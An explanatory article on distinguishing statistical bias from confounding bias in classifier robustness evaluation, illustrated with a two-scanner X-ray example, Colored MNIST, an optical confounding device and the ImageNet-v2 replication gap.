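# Separating statistical bias from confounding bias when evaluating the robustness of machine-learning classifiers

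## What statistical bias and confounding bias are

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for instance chest X-rays into those that show pneumonia and those that do not. Most classifiers today learn from a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct answers, called labels. An algorithm adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The developers then try the classifier on a test set, which holds labelled examples that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier labels correctly. Medical studies often also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

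A classifier's test set usually comes from the same source as its training set, but the places where people use the classifier usually differ from both. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a program that is trained on brain scans of mostly older patients, taken on a high-resolution research scanner, and then used in clinics with weaker scanners and a different mix of ages. A difference like this between the population a classifier was trained on and the population it is later used on is a distribution shift. Robustness is how much of its accuracy a classifier keeps when a specified condition of the data changes. The condition must be specified because a classifier may perform well with a new scanner and badly with younger patients.

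Robustness can be measured by comparing a classifier's scores before and after a change, but statistical bias or confounding bias can make either score misleading. Statistical bias is the difference between an estimate's average value and the true value in the population sampled. Its causes include wrong labels, selecting results because a noisy measurement came out high, and fitting a model of the wrong form. Better measurement, selection or modeling reduces it. Confounding bias arises from a nuisance variable, which is a property of an input or its source that should not decide the label, such as which scanner took an X-ray. It is the difference between what is observed in the data and what would be observed if someone set the nuisance variable independently of the label. Even unlimited, perfectly measured data of the same kind would not reduce it.

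### Confounders and selection

The epidemiology textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, introduces confounding with a researcher who wants to know whether one pedestrian looking up makes others look up. She finds that they do tend to look up together. But pedestrians also look up when they hear a loud noise overhead, and the noise is a confounder because it causes both the first pedestrian and the others to look up.

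In a classifier's data, a confounder is a variable that influences both the inputs and the labels, creating an association between them that doesn't come from one causing the other. Suppose two towns each have a hospital. One town has a mine, so lung disease is common there, and its hospital uses scanner A. The other town has little lung disease, and its hospital uses scanner B. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from town to disease, because mine dust damages lungs, and another runs from town to image, because each scanner leaves its own marks on the picture. A third arrow runs from disease to image, because diseased lungs look different, and the classifier is supposed to use this link. But it can also use the scanner's marks to infer the town, and the town to predict disease. Hernán and Robins call such a path through a shared cause a backdoor path. The scanner doesn't cause lung disease,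 but knowing which scanner took an image helps to predict it, and would still help if the hospitals sent a million more images.

A confounder also complicates distribution shifts. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that when a hidden cause of both inputs and labels changes, the mix of inputs, the mix of labels and the relation between them can all change at once. If next year's patients come mostly from the mining town, more of the images will show disease and more will come from scanner A.

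The link between scanner marks and disease is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that need not hold outside the data at hand. A classifier that has learned to use it has learned a shortcut. "Spurious" is a slightly unfortunate word, which Hernán and Robins trace to Karl Pearson in 1899. They object that associations from common causes are real, but do not mean what they first seem to mean. "Confounder" causes more trouble. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), an overview, warns that many machine-learning papers use the word for the shortcut feature itself. Strictly, the confounder in the example is the town, the scanner is the nuisance variable, and the scanner's marks are the feature that can become a shortcut.

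An association can also arise without a common cause, because of which cases enter the data. In another version of Hernán and Robins's pedestrian example, the researcher runs an experiment in which she looks up at random, so the noise cannot be a confounder. Afterwards she can analyse only the people who consent. Shy people, who seldom look up, tend to refuse, and so do people who saw her look up, because they feel tricked. Those who saw her look up and still consented are therefore less shy than average, so more of them looked up, regardless of whether she influenced them.

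*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. If age and smoking are unrelated in the population but both raise the risk of bladder cancer, a statistician who studies only people with bladder cancer will find the two associated, because young patients are more likely than older ones to have another risk factor, such as smoking. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) retells the best-known story of misleading selection, in which Abraham Wald explained that damage on returning warplanes clustered in certain places because planes hit elsewhere never came back.

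Selection can create associations in test sets in the same way. Castro and colleagues classify selection by what it depends on. Excluding blurred images changes the mix of images, and admitting patients by diagnosis changes how common the disease is. When selection depends jointly on image and diagnosis, as in their example of curated benchmark datasets, it creates a new association between them. Suppose scanner and disease are unrelated in a set of 4,000 X-rays, with 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients on each of two scanners. A curator keeps 900 of the sick and 100 of the healthy from scanner A, and 100 of the sick and 900 of the healthy from scanner B. In the resulting dataset, 90% of the positives come from A and 90% of the negatives from B, even though no common cause links scanner and disease.

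Epidemiologists distinguish confounding, selection bias and measurement bias, which Hernán lists as three types of systematic bias. Hernán adds that economists sometimes call confounding "selection bias". When interpreting a test score, however, selection on scanner and diagnosis belongs with confounding, because collecting twice as much data under the same rules would not change the association between them. Selecting results because a noisy measurement came out high counts as statistical bias, as does measurement error, because better measurements would remove it.

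### The parts of a test score

Measuring how misleading a score is requires a reference population. A natural choice is one in which the label and the nuisance variable are independent and everything else is unchanged. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this the nuisance-randomized distribution and illustrates it with a classifier of cows and penguins. Photographs mostly show cows on grass and penguins near snow, but in the randomized version either animal is equally likely to appear on either background. The original data follow p(y) · p(z | y) · p(x | y, z), where y is the label, z is the nuisance variable and x is the input. The reference population replaces p(z | y) with p(z), so the background no longer depends on the animal.

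Now let M be the measured accuracy of a classifier, and E the average that M would take over many test sets collected and labelled in the same way. Let P be the classifier's true accuracy in the population those test sets come from, and I its accuracy when label and nuisance variable are independent. Then

M − I = (M − E) + (E − P) + (P − I)

or, in words,

measured accuracy − accuracy under independence = random error + statistical bias + confounding bias.

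The equation holds because E and P cancel, and it is useful because each bracket has a different cause and remedy. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of definitions for predictors, which the equation extends to test scores. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) earlier made a similar split, dividing a classifier's error into a learning gap, which comes from using finite data to estimate performance in the unconfounded population, and a structural gap, which comes from moving between that population and the one where the classifier is used.

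Random error is the part of an estimate's error that averages out over repeated samples. UC Davis' *Chapter 10*, a set of course notes on the Hernán and Robins book, imagines an effectively infinite population, where random variability disappears and systematic biases remain. How much random error a score has depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions, as ExecutiveGov reported. Which questions happened to be included matters only when estimating accuracy over the wider population, which is what claims about robustness nearly always concern.

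The confounding term also depends on a judgement about which variables are nuisances, which no dataset can supply. Jones and colleagues argue that a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans should use age, because age is a genuine risk factor and will still be one in the clinic. They treat a link between race and skin disease differently when it appears only because some groups have worse access to dermatologists. Their rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased setting where people will use the classifier and ask whether the association would still exist there.

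### Two scanners

In the collection described earlier, half the cases are positive, 90% of the positives come from scanner A, and 90% of the negatives come from scanner B. A classifier that detects only the scanner, and labels an image positive only if it comes from scanner A, has an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.9, counting ties as half. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the accuracy (the typical size of its random error) is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. With 100,000 images, the standard error falls to about 0.095 points, but the expected accuracy is still 90%.

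On a balanced test set, where each scanner supplies as many positives as negatives, the same classifier scores 50%. On a reversed one, where 90% of the positives come from scanner B, it scores 10%. Compare a classifier that ignores the scanner and reads the disease correctly 80% of the time on either machine:

| Test set | Positives from scanner A | Negatives from scanner A | Scanner reader | Disease reader |
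|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% | 80% |

The disease reader does worse than the scanner reader on the first test and better on the other two. For the scanner reader, confounding bias is +40 points on the original test and −40 on the reversed one. In all three test sets, half the images are positive and half come from each scanner. Checking the mix of diagnoses and the mix of scanners separately would therefore not distinguish the test sets, which differ only in how diagnoses are paired with scanners.

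Training on the original data favours the scanner reader even if the algorithm has no flaw. Suppose a classifier has both clues, and that they err independently. The scanner's marks favour one answer by 9 to 1, and the signs of disease favour one by 4 to 1. When the clues conflict, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the scanner's answer. The most accurate rule on these data therefore always follows the scanner, whatever the lungs show. More generally, Jones and colleagues point out that bias in a dataset would show up even in a "perfect" model, one with no error on that dataset.

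Experiments have produced results very close to the 10%. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with added colours that predict the label. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that standard training and various methods designed for distribution shift scored no more than 10.5% when the test set reversed the colour link, although 75% was attainable. The paper's own method scored about 50 points higher. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that performance on clinical data also fell below chance after an artificial correlation was flipped. One comparison model in that study scored exceptionally well by relying completely on the correlation in the test data, so it would have transferred very poorly.

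If the hospital recorded which scanner took each image, an evaluator can recover the 50% from the original test set by weighting the cases. Makar and colleagues weight each case by the share of cases with its label times the share with its nuisance value, divided by the share with both. Out of 1,000 images, the 900 with the usual pairing each get a weight of 0.25/0.45, about 0.56, and the 100 with the unusual pairing each get 0.25/0.05, which is 5. The scanner reader's weighted accuracy is then 50%. The weighted estimates are less precise because 100 images carry half of the total weight. For the disease reader, the standard error rises from about 1.3 points to about 2.1.

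Statistical bias behaves differently in the same example. Suppose a hurried annotator flips 5% of the labels at random. The disease reader now scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%, on all three tests. A million more images from the same annotator would still give 77%, but careful relabelling would return the score to 80%. Noisy selection pushes scores upwards instead. If a team tries 20 classifiers that are all truly 80% accurate, each on its own 1,000 images, and reports the best result, that result will be about 2.4 points too high on average. Developers who keep going back to one test set run a related risk. Castro and colleagues warn that information from the test set leaks into training and the reported performance becomes unrealistic.

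A single score does not show which of these things has happened. Puli and colleagues note that the relation between label and inputs is fixed within any one distribution, so the training distribution alone is not enough to discover a spurious correlation. Comparing scores from two hospitals helps, but either bias can still make a classifier look more robust or more fragile than it is. Statistical bias can make it look robust when a team tries many classifiers on the second hospital's small test set and reports one that scored well by luck. It can make it look fragile when the second hospital's labels contain more mistakes than the first's. Confounding bias can make it look robust when both hospitals pair scanner and disease in the same way, so the shortcut still works. It can make it look fragile when the second hospital reverses the pairing, which lowers the score below what the classifier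 would get with no pairing at all. When the scores differ, evaluators can ask whether more cases, better measurement, or breaking the association between the label and the nuisance variable would remove the gap.

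## An optical experiment with a known confounder

Evaluators can rarely measure how much of a model's error comes from confounding, because they don't know what the right predictions would be without it. *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis* (2017) describes a small optical device, built by Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, for which they could work out those predictions. Akbar and colleagues later used recordings from the device to test ways of reducing confounding bias. Models of the device predict a voltage instead of a category, which makes their errors easier to break into components than an accuracy score.

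### Two biases in one prediction

Akbar and colleagues consider an outcome Y that depends on an input X and on a hidden confounder C:

Y = f(X) + ε(C) + noise

Here f is the causal function. It gives the average outcome if someone sets X to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it, which is called an intervention. A model trained on recorded data aims instead at E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among the cases where X happened to equal x. The two differ because the value of X carries information about C. If h̄(x) is the model's average prediction at x over many training sets, the definitions are

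statistical bias at x = E[Y | X = x] − h̄(x)

confounding bias at x = f(x) − E[Y | X = x]

Statistical bias is a property of the estimator, and Akbar and colleagues attribute it to a wrong model form. The formula for confounding bias contains no prediction, so this bias is a property of the data and is the same for every model trained on them. In both formulas, a negative bias means that the estimate is too high, which is the opposite of the sign convention used above for test scores.

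To measure the resulting error, they use the causal excess risk. This is how much worse a model predicts than f does when someone draws X at random from its usual values, independently of C. Under that intervention Y = f(X) + ξ, where ξ combines the confounder's contribution with the noise, averages zero and is independent of X. The expected squared error of a trained model ĥ is therefore

E[(Y − ĥ(X))²] = E[ξ²] + E[(f(X) − ĥ(X))²]

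The cross term, 2E[ξ(f(X) − ĥ(X))], is zero because ξ averages zero whatever the value of X. The function f would itself have an error of E[ξ²], so the excess is the last term. The next step is to average over training sets and write f − ĥ as (f − h̄) + (h̄ − ĥ). The second part averages zero at every x, so the cross term disappears again:

average causal excess risk = E[(f(X) − h̄(X))²] + E[(h̄(X) − ĥ(X))²] = squared bias + variance

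A larger training set reduces the variance. The bias, f − h̄, is the sum of the confounding bias and the statistical bias, and squaring that sum gives

squared bias = E[(confounding bias)²] + E[(statistical bias)²] + 2E[confounding bias × statistical bias]

This time the cross term can be nonzero. If the two biases have opposite signs, it is negative, and the total can be smaller than the total either bias would produce alone.

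### When the biases cancel

Suppose C and N are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), X = C + N, and Y = X + C + noise. Raising X by one unit through an intervention raises Y by one unit, so the causal slope is 1. In recorded data, however, half of the variance of X comes from C, so when X is one unit higher, C is on average half a unit higher and Y is on average 1.5 units higher. The best predictive slope is 1.5, and the confounding bias at X = x is x − 1.5x, or −0.5x.

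Now suppose a training method pulls the slope towards zero, as many do to reduce variance, and ends up at 1.2. The statistical bias is 1.5x − 1.2x = +0.3x, and the total error is only −0.2x. The lower half of the table shows the same proportional shrinkage when the confounder lowers Y instead, so that Y = X − C + noise.

| Confounder's effect on Y | Slope of model | Confounding bias | Statistical bias | Total | Squared bias |
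|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 1.5 | −0.5x | 0 | −0.5x | 0.50 |
| Raises it | 1.2 | −0.5x | +0.3x | −0.2x | 0.08 |
| Lowers it | 0.5 | +0.5x | 0 | +0.5x | 0.50 |
| Lowers it | 0.4 | +0.5x | +0.1x | +0.6x | 0.72 |

The confounding bias is −0.5x for both models. The total error falls from 0.50 to 0.08 because shrinkage in the second model adds an error in the opposite direction. A smaller total error therefore does not show that there is less confounding. When the confounder lowers Y, the same shrinkage makes the error larger.

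The recorded data alone don't determine how much shrinkage is best for causal prediction. In *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022), Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues study linear models that all produce the same distribution of recorded data but differ in how strongly they are confounded. They prove that the best amount of shrinkage increases with the strength of the confounding. When their measure of confounding strength is negative, it is less than the best amount for ordinary prediction.

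### The device

Janzing and Schölkopf built a device to generate their own data because real data usually contain unknown confounders besides the obvious ones. A webcam films a television, and software reduces each picture to 3 × 3 pixels. A laptop screen shows these nine pixels as an image about 10 centimetres wide, and a light sensor about 10 centimetres away measures the brightness. The nine pixel values are the input X, and the sensor's voltage is the outcome Y.

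The confounder C is a random voltage that controls two LEDs, one in front of the webcam and one in front of the sensor. It changes the pixels and the sensor reading together, but the second LED's light reaches the sensor directly, not through the image. The television makes X vary for reasons unrelated to C. A towel over the sensor and screen keeps daylight from becoming another confounder.

The experimenters recorded the LED voltage, so they could calculate the strength of the confounding on a scale from 0 (no confounding) to 1 (only confounding). They checked the calculation on two control set-ups with 1,000 samples each. In one, the laptop showed randomly chosen sections of a fixed picture, which rules out confounding, and the calculation gave 0.0000007. In the other, no light from the television or the screen reached the sensor, so only the LEDs linked it to the pixels, and the calculation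 gave 0.998.

They also tried to estimate the confounding without the LED voltage. Their method uses the patterns in which the nine pixels vary together, and assumes that the pixels' true effects have no special relation to these patterns. Under this assumption, a confounder typically shifts the regression coefficients towards patterns that vary little. The method estimated a confounding strength of 0 for the unconfounded set-up but only 0.68 for the purely confounded one. When both kinds of link were present, its estimates rose with the true strength but tended to be too low.

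Janzing and Schölkopf think that the assumption fails on this device. The pixels tend to brighten together and each one brightens the sensor, so the true effects already line up with a pattern that varies a lot, which masks the confounding. Their more general method in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models* (2018) gave 0.768 for the purely confounded set-up and also tended to underestimate confounding. The images and sensor readings alone would have given an evaluator a useful warning of confounding, but not a reliable measure of it.

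### Recovering the true function

Akbar and colleagues use the LED voltage to estimate f. In each of 12 datasets, they regress the sensor reading on the LED voltage and a polynomial in the pixel values. They choose the polynomial degree from 1 to 5 that best explains the data, usually 2. Then they remove the LED's contribution from the fitted model and treat the rest as the true function. In the numerical example above, regressing Y on both X and C would give each a coefficient of 1, and then removing C's term would leave the correct slope for X.

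The methods under test do not receive the LED voltage. They get 1,000 samples from each dataset and use the same polynomial degree as the true function. If a method could fit only a straight line to a curved function, the poor fit would add statistical bias, and the total error would no longer isolate confounding. Matching the degree may not remove this bias completely, because the best prediction from the recorded data also includes the LED's average contribution for each image, which need not be a polynomial of the same degree.

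Akbar and colleagues test data augmentation as a remedy, training on randomly altered inputs while keeping the original outcomes. If the alterations leave f(X) unchanged, this is equivalent to training on data from an intervention on the inputs. For a linear model with unlimited data, they prove that such augmentation never increases the causal excess risk. It lowers the risk only if the alterations affect features involved in the spurious correlation. They also test an extension, IV-like regression, which penalises errors that are predictable from the alterations. It is named after instrumental variables, sources of variation in the input that are unrelated to the confounder. They kept the number of training samples constant throughout, so augmentation could not help merely by enlarging the dataset.

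They score each method by its causal excess risk divided by the sum of that risk and the risk of a constant prediction. A perfect model scores 0. These are the averages over the 12 datasets, with a range where they tried several ways of setting the IV-like penalty:

| Alteration | Ordinary regression | Augmentation | IV-like regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.639–0.662 |
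| Rotations and flips | 0.827 | 0.617 | 0.619–0.623 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.827 | 0.513 | 0.527–0.540 |
| All of these | 0.823 | 0.513 | 0.509–0.574 |

Augmentation reduced the error with every kind of alteration. The evidence for the IV-like extension is weaker. The extension did noticeably better than plain augmentation only with Gaussian noise, and even there the difference was smaller than the standard errors of about 0.08 to 0.09.

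The scale also exaggerates the improvement. A model that ignores the image and always predicts the average voltage scores 0.5, because its risk is half of the sum. On average, ordinary regression did much worse than this model, and even the best methods in the table did no better than it. A method could move from 0.827 to 0.5 by shrinking every coefficient to zero, which would reduce the total error without removing any confounding from the data.

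This matters most for the Gaussian noise. A brighter pixel raises the sensor reading, so adding noise to the recorded pixels while keeping the old reading breaks the condition that f(X) stays unchanged. The noise had a tenth of the variance of the inputs, and in a linear regression such noise divides every coefficient by 1.1. In the numerical example, it would reduce a slope of 1.5 to about 1.36, closer to the truth, but it would also reduce a slope of 0.5 to about 0.45, further from the truth. Shuffling the pixels comes closer to meeting the condition because it preserves their total brightness, and it worked better. Akbar and colleagues acknowledge that causal excess risk can include statistical bias, but they argue that augmentation changes the data and that confounding bias is a property of the data.

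Deliberate shrinkage had little effect in the same comparison. Janzing's method in *Causal Regularization* (2019) uses only the inputs and outcomes to set the amount of shrinkage. Its original test on the device clearly improved the predictions in three cases and worsened them in none. Akbar and colleagues found that it scored about 0.82, almost the same as ordinary regression. One possible reason is that methods of this kind tend to underestimate the device's confounding and would therefore shrink too little.

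Another limit is that the "true" function is itself a regression estimate. If the polynomial misses part of the sensor's response, or the LED's contribution doesn't simply add to the image's, the error affects every method's score. Newer devices give experimenters more control. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) uses data from a light tunnel with known causal relations among its controllable lamp, two rotating polarising filters and several sensors. In *ProximalFM* (2026), the experimenters set the confounding LED and the other inputs themselves. They still have to assume that the device stays stable during each sequence and that the order of measurements has little effect.

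### Coloured digits

Akbar and colleagues' only test of a classifier uses Colored MNIST, the digits with misleading colours mentioned earlier. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and 5 to 9 as class 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that identified every digit correctly would match the label 75% of the time. They then coloured class 1 red and class 0 green, but swapped the colours for 10% of the images in one training set, 20% in the other and 90% in the test set. Colour alone therefore predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

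A network with standard training scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. The training score is higher than the 85% that the best possible rule would achieve on new images of the same kind, so the network had probably also memorised some of the flipped labels. The same network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test data. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, which penalises a classifier when the relation between its output and the label differs between the two training sets, scored 66.9%.

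There is no common cause in this dataset, because the label determines the colour. Akbar and colleagues use "confounding" more broadly, for any difference between what the data show and what an intervention would show. For example, if someone chose both the digit and the colour to make a green 7, the label would be 1 with probability 0.75, because only the random flips could make it 0. In the combined training data, the probability that a green 7 has label 1 is (0.75 × 0.15) / (0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85), or about 0.35, so the most accurate classifier puts the image in class 0. By the definition above, the confounding bias is about +0.40. In the test data, the probability for the same image is about 0.96, and the bias is about −0.21.

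Accuracy does not split into squared bias and variance as squared error does. If a classifier's estimate for the green 7 rises from 0.35 to 0.45, the estimate is less biased, but the classifier still gives the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't change.

Akbar and colleagues augmented the images with small changes in hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. Augmentation improved test accuracy substantially over standard training, and a version of IV-like regression did best overall. Their theorems cover only linear models, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental, with no theoretical guarantee.

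Statistical bias can also enter a test designed to expose a shortcut. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for their method and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test sets, but chose the settings for standard training arbitrarily. The 66.9% is therefore probably higher than the method would achieve without access to the test set. In a variant of the experiment with squared error, choosing settings by the training sets alone would have selected a network that did notably worse on the test than one that ignores the image. Akbar and colleagues chose the penalty for their best-performing version by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. Test results don't influence this choice, but colour still predicts the label in the held-out images,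 so cross-validation can favour settings that preserve the shortcut.

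## The accuracy drop on ImageNet-v2 and the noisy measurements behind it

ImageNet, released in 2009, is a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. Its creators gathered candidate images for each class from sites such as Flickr. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to pick the images that showed the class, and kept those that a convincing majority picked. For most of the following decade, researchers tested their classifiers on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs, often adjusting the classifiers to raise the score. By 2019 it was unclear how much of the apparent progress would carry over to new photographs.

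In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to answer the title's question by building the test set again. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals, copied the original instructions, and had at least ten workers judge each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept it as an example of its class. The workers also judged some of the original test images so that the two sets could be compared.

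Classifiers are more accurate on images with a high selection frequency, so the new test set needed the same mix of frequencies as the original. For each class, Recht and colleagues sorted images into bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the original proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin. Medical researchers match patients by age for the same reason, to keep a known difference between groups from distorting the comparison. The resulting test set, ImageNet-v2, has 10,000 images.

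Every classifier did worse on ImageNet-v2 than on the original test set, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Random error could not explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images it is only about one point either way. Adaptation to the old test set was also an unlikely explanation. It should have made later classifiers' gains carry over less well, since those classifiers had gone through more rounds of tuning, but each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.11 extra points on the new one.

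Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They also built two other test sets from the same candidates, which showed how much the selection rule matters:

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

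The original test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. The matched images were, if anything, slightly easier than the originals by this measure, yet classifiers' accuracy was almost 12 percentage points lower on them.

### Why equal readings can hide unequal images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an explanation in the matching step. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all potential workers who would accept it. A reading from ten workers is noisy but unbiased, meaning that over many groups of ten it would average out to the true frequency. But images with a reading of 0.8 don't necessarily have an average true frequency of 0.8, because that average depends on which pool of images they came from.

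Suppose every image is either clear, in which case 90% of workers accept it, or unclear, in which case 50% do. The chance that exactly eight out of ten workers accept an image, giving a reading of 0.8, is 19.4% if it is clear and 4.4% if it is unclear. Now suppose that 80% of ImageNet's images are clear, but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are, since nobody has filtered them yet. Among images with a reading of 0.8, about 95% of those from ImageNet are clear, but only about 52% of those from Flickr are, because the Flickr pool contains so many unclear images that many reach 0.8 by chance. The average true frequency is about 0.88 in the first group and 0.71 in the second. A curator who treats the two groups as equivalent will replace clear images with unclear ones, even though no worker has made a systematic mistake.

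### How much of the unfiltered pool gets in

Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model to show how the error depends on the number of workers. Let s be an image's true selection frequency. Suppose that s follows a Beta(a, b) distribution among the Flickr candidates, which means that its density is proportional to s^(a−1) · (1−s)^(b−1). In ImageNet, s follows a Beta(a+1, b) distribution. This has one more factor of s, so it favours images that workers accept more often:

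ImageNet density = ((a+b)/a) · s · pool density

A curator who knew s could keep each candidate with a probability proportional to s, and the new set would match ImageNet exactly. In practice the curator knows only k, the number of workers out of n who accepted the image. Matching on readings means keeping candidates in proportion to how common their value of k is in ImageNet compared with the pool. By the formula above, this ratio is (a+b)/a times the average true frequency of the candidates that received k acceptances. For a beta distribution that average is (k+a)/(n+a+b), so

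ratio for reading k = ((a+b)/a) · (k+a)/(n+a+b)

An image with true frequency s receives ns acceptances on average. Its overall chance of entering the new set is therefore proportional to ns + a, where it should have been proportional to s. Multiplying the pool density by the ratio, with ns in place of k, and separating the two terms gives

new density = n/(n+a+b) · ImageNet density + (a+b)/(n+a+b) · pool density

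The new set is a mixture. Part of it has the intended distribution, and the rest looks as if the curator had drawn it from the pool without any filtering. With a = b = 2, the average true frequency is 0.5 in the pool and 0.6 in ImageNet, and the formula gives these results:

| Workers per image | Weight on the unfiltered pool | Average reading in the new set | Average true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
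| 5 | 44% | 0.60 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.571 |
| 40 | 9% | 0.60 | 0.591 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.60 | 0.596 |

The model is only an illustration, and Engstrom and colleagues fit more flexible distributions to the real data. Still, it shows that the error shrinks but never disappears as the number of workers grows, and that the error can't be detected from the average reading, which is 0.60 in every row, exactly as in ImageNet.

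### Measuring again

Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain why the original readings cannot reveal the problem. In their example, one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. No analysis of those flips could distinguish these fair coins from the rigged ones. Ten more flips of each coin would, because the fair coins would land heads only about half the time.

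The average reading of 0.73 for ImageNet-v2 has the same defect as the recorded flips. Recht and colleagues used those readings to choose the images, so images whose readings were high by chance were more likely to be included. The check that seemed to confirm the match reused the same inflated readings.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new readings. They showed workers all of ImageNet-v2 and part of the original test set, mixed in the same grids, with 40 workers seeing each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, each with a margin of 0.1 points. ImageNet-v2 had averaged two points higher than the original images in the first readings (73% against 71%), but it averaged 4.5 points lower in the new ones.

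Both averages also rose a lot, which selection on noisy readings cannot explain. The new study differed from the earlier one in admitting only workers with a good record, paying them more, and putting a larger share of good images in each grid. Engstrom and colleagues argue that these changes should have affected both sets about equally, since workers could not tell which set an image came from. That is plausible but not certain, because more careful workers might be stricter about the kind of image that is common in ImageNet-v2.

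The stronger evidence comes from three checks on Recht and colleagues' own data, which don't depend on the new workers at all:

- **Fewer readings.** Without any matching, classifiers were 20.8 points less accurate on the Flickr candidates than on ImageNet. Matching on five workers' readings reduced the gap to 14.0 points, and matching on ten reduced it to 12.2. The gap was still shrinking at ten, where the data ran out.
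- **Separate readings.** Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image and used the remaining workers to check the result. The selected images averaged 0.71 on the readings used for matching, the same as ImageNet, but only 0.69 on the readings held back.
- **An easier pool.** They removed candidates that fewer than two out of four held-back workers had accepted, and then matched as before. The average readings barely changed, but classifiers were about 3 points more accurate on the resulting set. If matching had worked, the choice of pool would not have mattered.

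The difference is only about half as large in the second check as in the new readings, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the original images were better matched. For example, if half of the workers had ignored the task and accepted nothing, the difference between the two averages would have halved without any change in the images.

### The corrected gap

A difference in selection frequency is not yet a difference in accuracy. To convert one into the other, Engstrom and colleagues ask how accurate a classifier would be on ImageNet-v2 if its images were reweighted to have the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet. Call this the adjusted accuracy. Apart from a small random error, the drop then splits in two:

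original accuracy − new accuracy = (original accuracy − adjusted accuracy) + (adjusted accuracy − new accuracy)

The first bracket is the part of the drop that still needs an explanation, and the second is the part that comes from the difference in selection frequency. The adjusted accuracy has to be estimated, because nobody can observe an image's true selection frequency.

The simplest estimate treats the readings as exact. For each reading, such as 30 out of 40 workers accepting an image, it multiplies the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-v2 images with that reading by the share of ImageNet images with the same reading, then adds up the products. This reduces the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. But it still matches images on noisy readings, so it has the same kind of bias as the original procedure, though less of it because more workers judged each image.

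A second estimate corrects for this with the jackknife, which leaves out one worker's judgement at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. If the bias is c/n for some constant c, going from n workers to n − 1 changes it by c/(n(n−1)), and multiplying that change by n − 1 gives the bias. With this correction, the gap is 4.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues found that the bias was not exactly proportional to 1/n, and that the jackknife probably corrects too little.

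The third estimate models the noise directly. It assumes that each image has a true selection frequency, that each of its 40 workers selects it independently with that probability, and that the true frequencies in each dataset follow a mixture of three beta distributions. It then fits a smooth curve for the classifier's accuracy at each true frequency. This gives a gap of 3.6 ± 1.5 points, compared with an original gap of 11.7 ± 1.0. Using fewer than half of the workers, or a model with over four times as many parameters, gave similar results.

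| Adjustment with the new readings | Remaining gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Readings from 5 workers | 8.5 |
| Readings from 10 workers | 7.3 |
| Readings from 40 workers | 5.7 |
| 40 workers, with jackknife | 4.6 |
| 40 workers, with fitted model | 3.6 |

The first four rows require no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and they already account for half of the drop. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the data, so the exact figure of 3.6 is less certain than the conclusion that most of the drop came from selection frequency.

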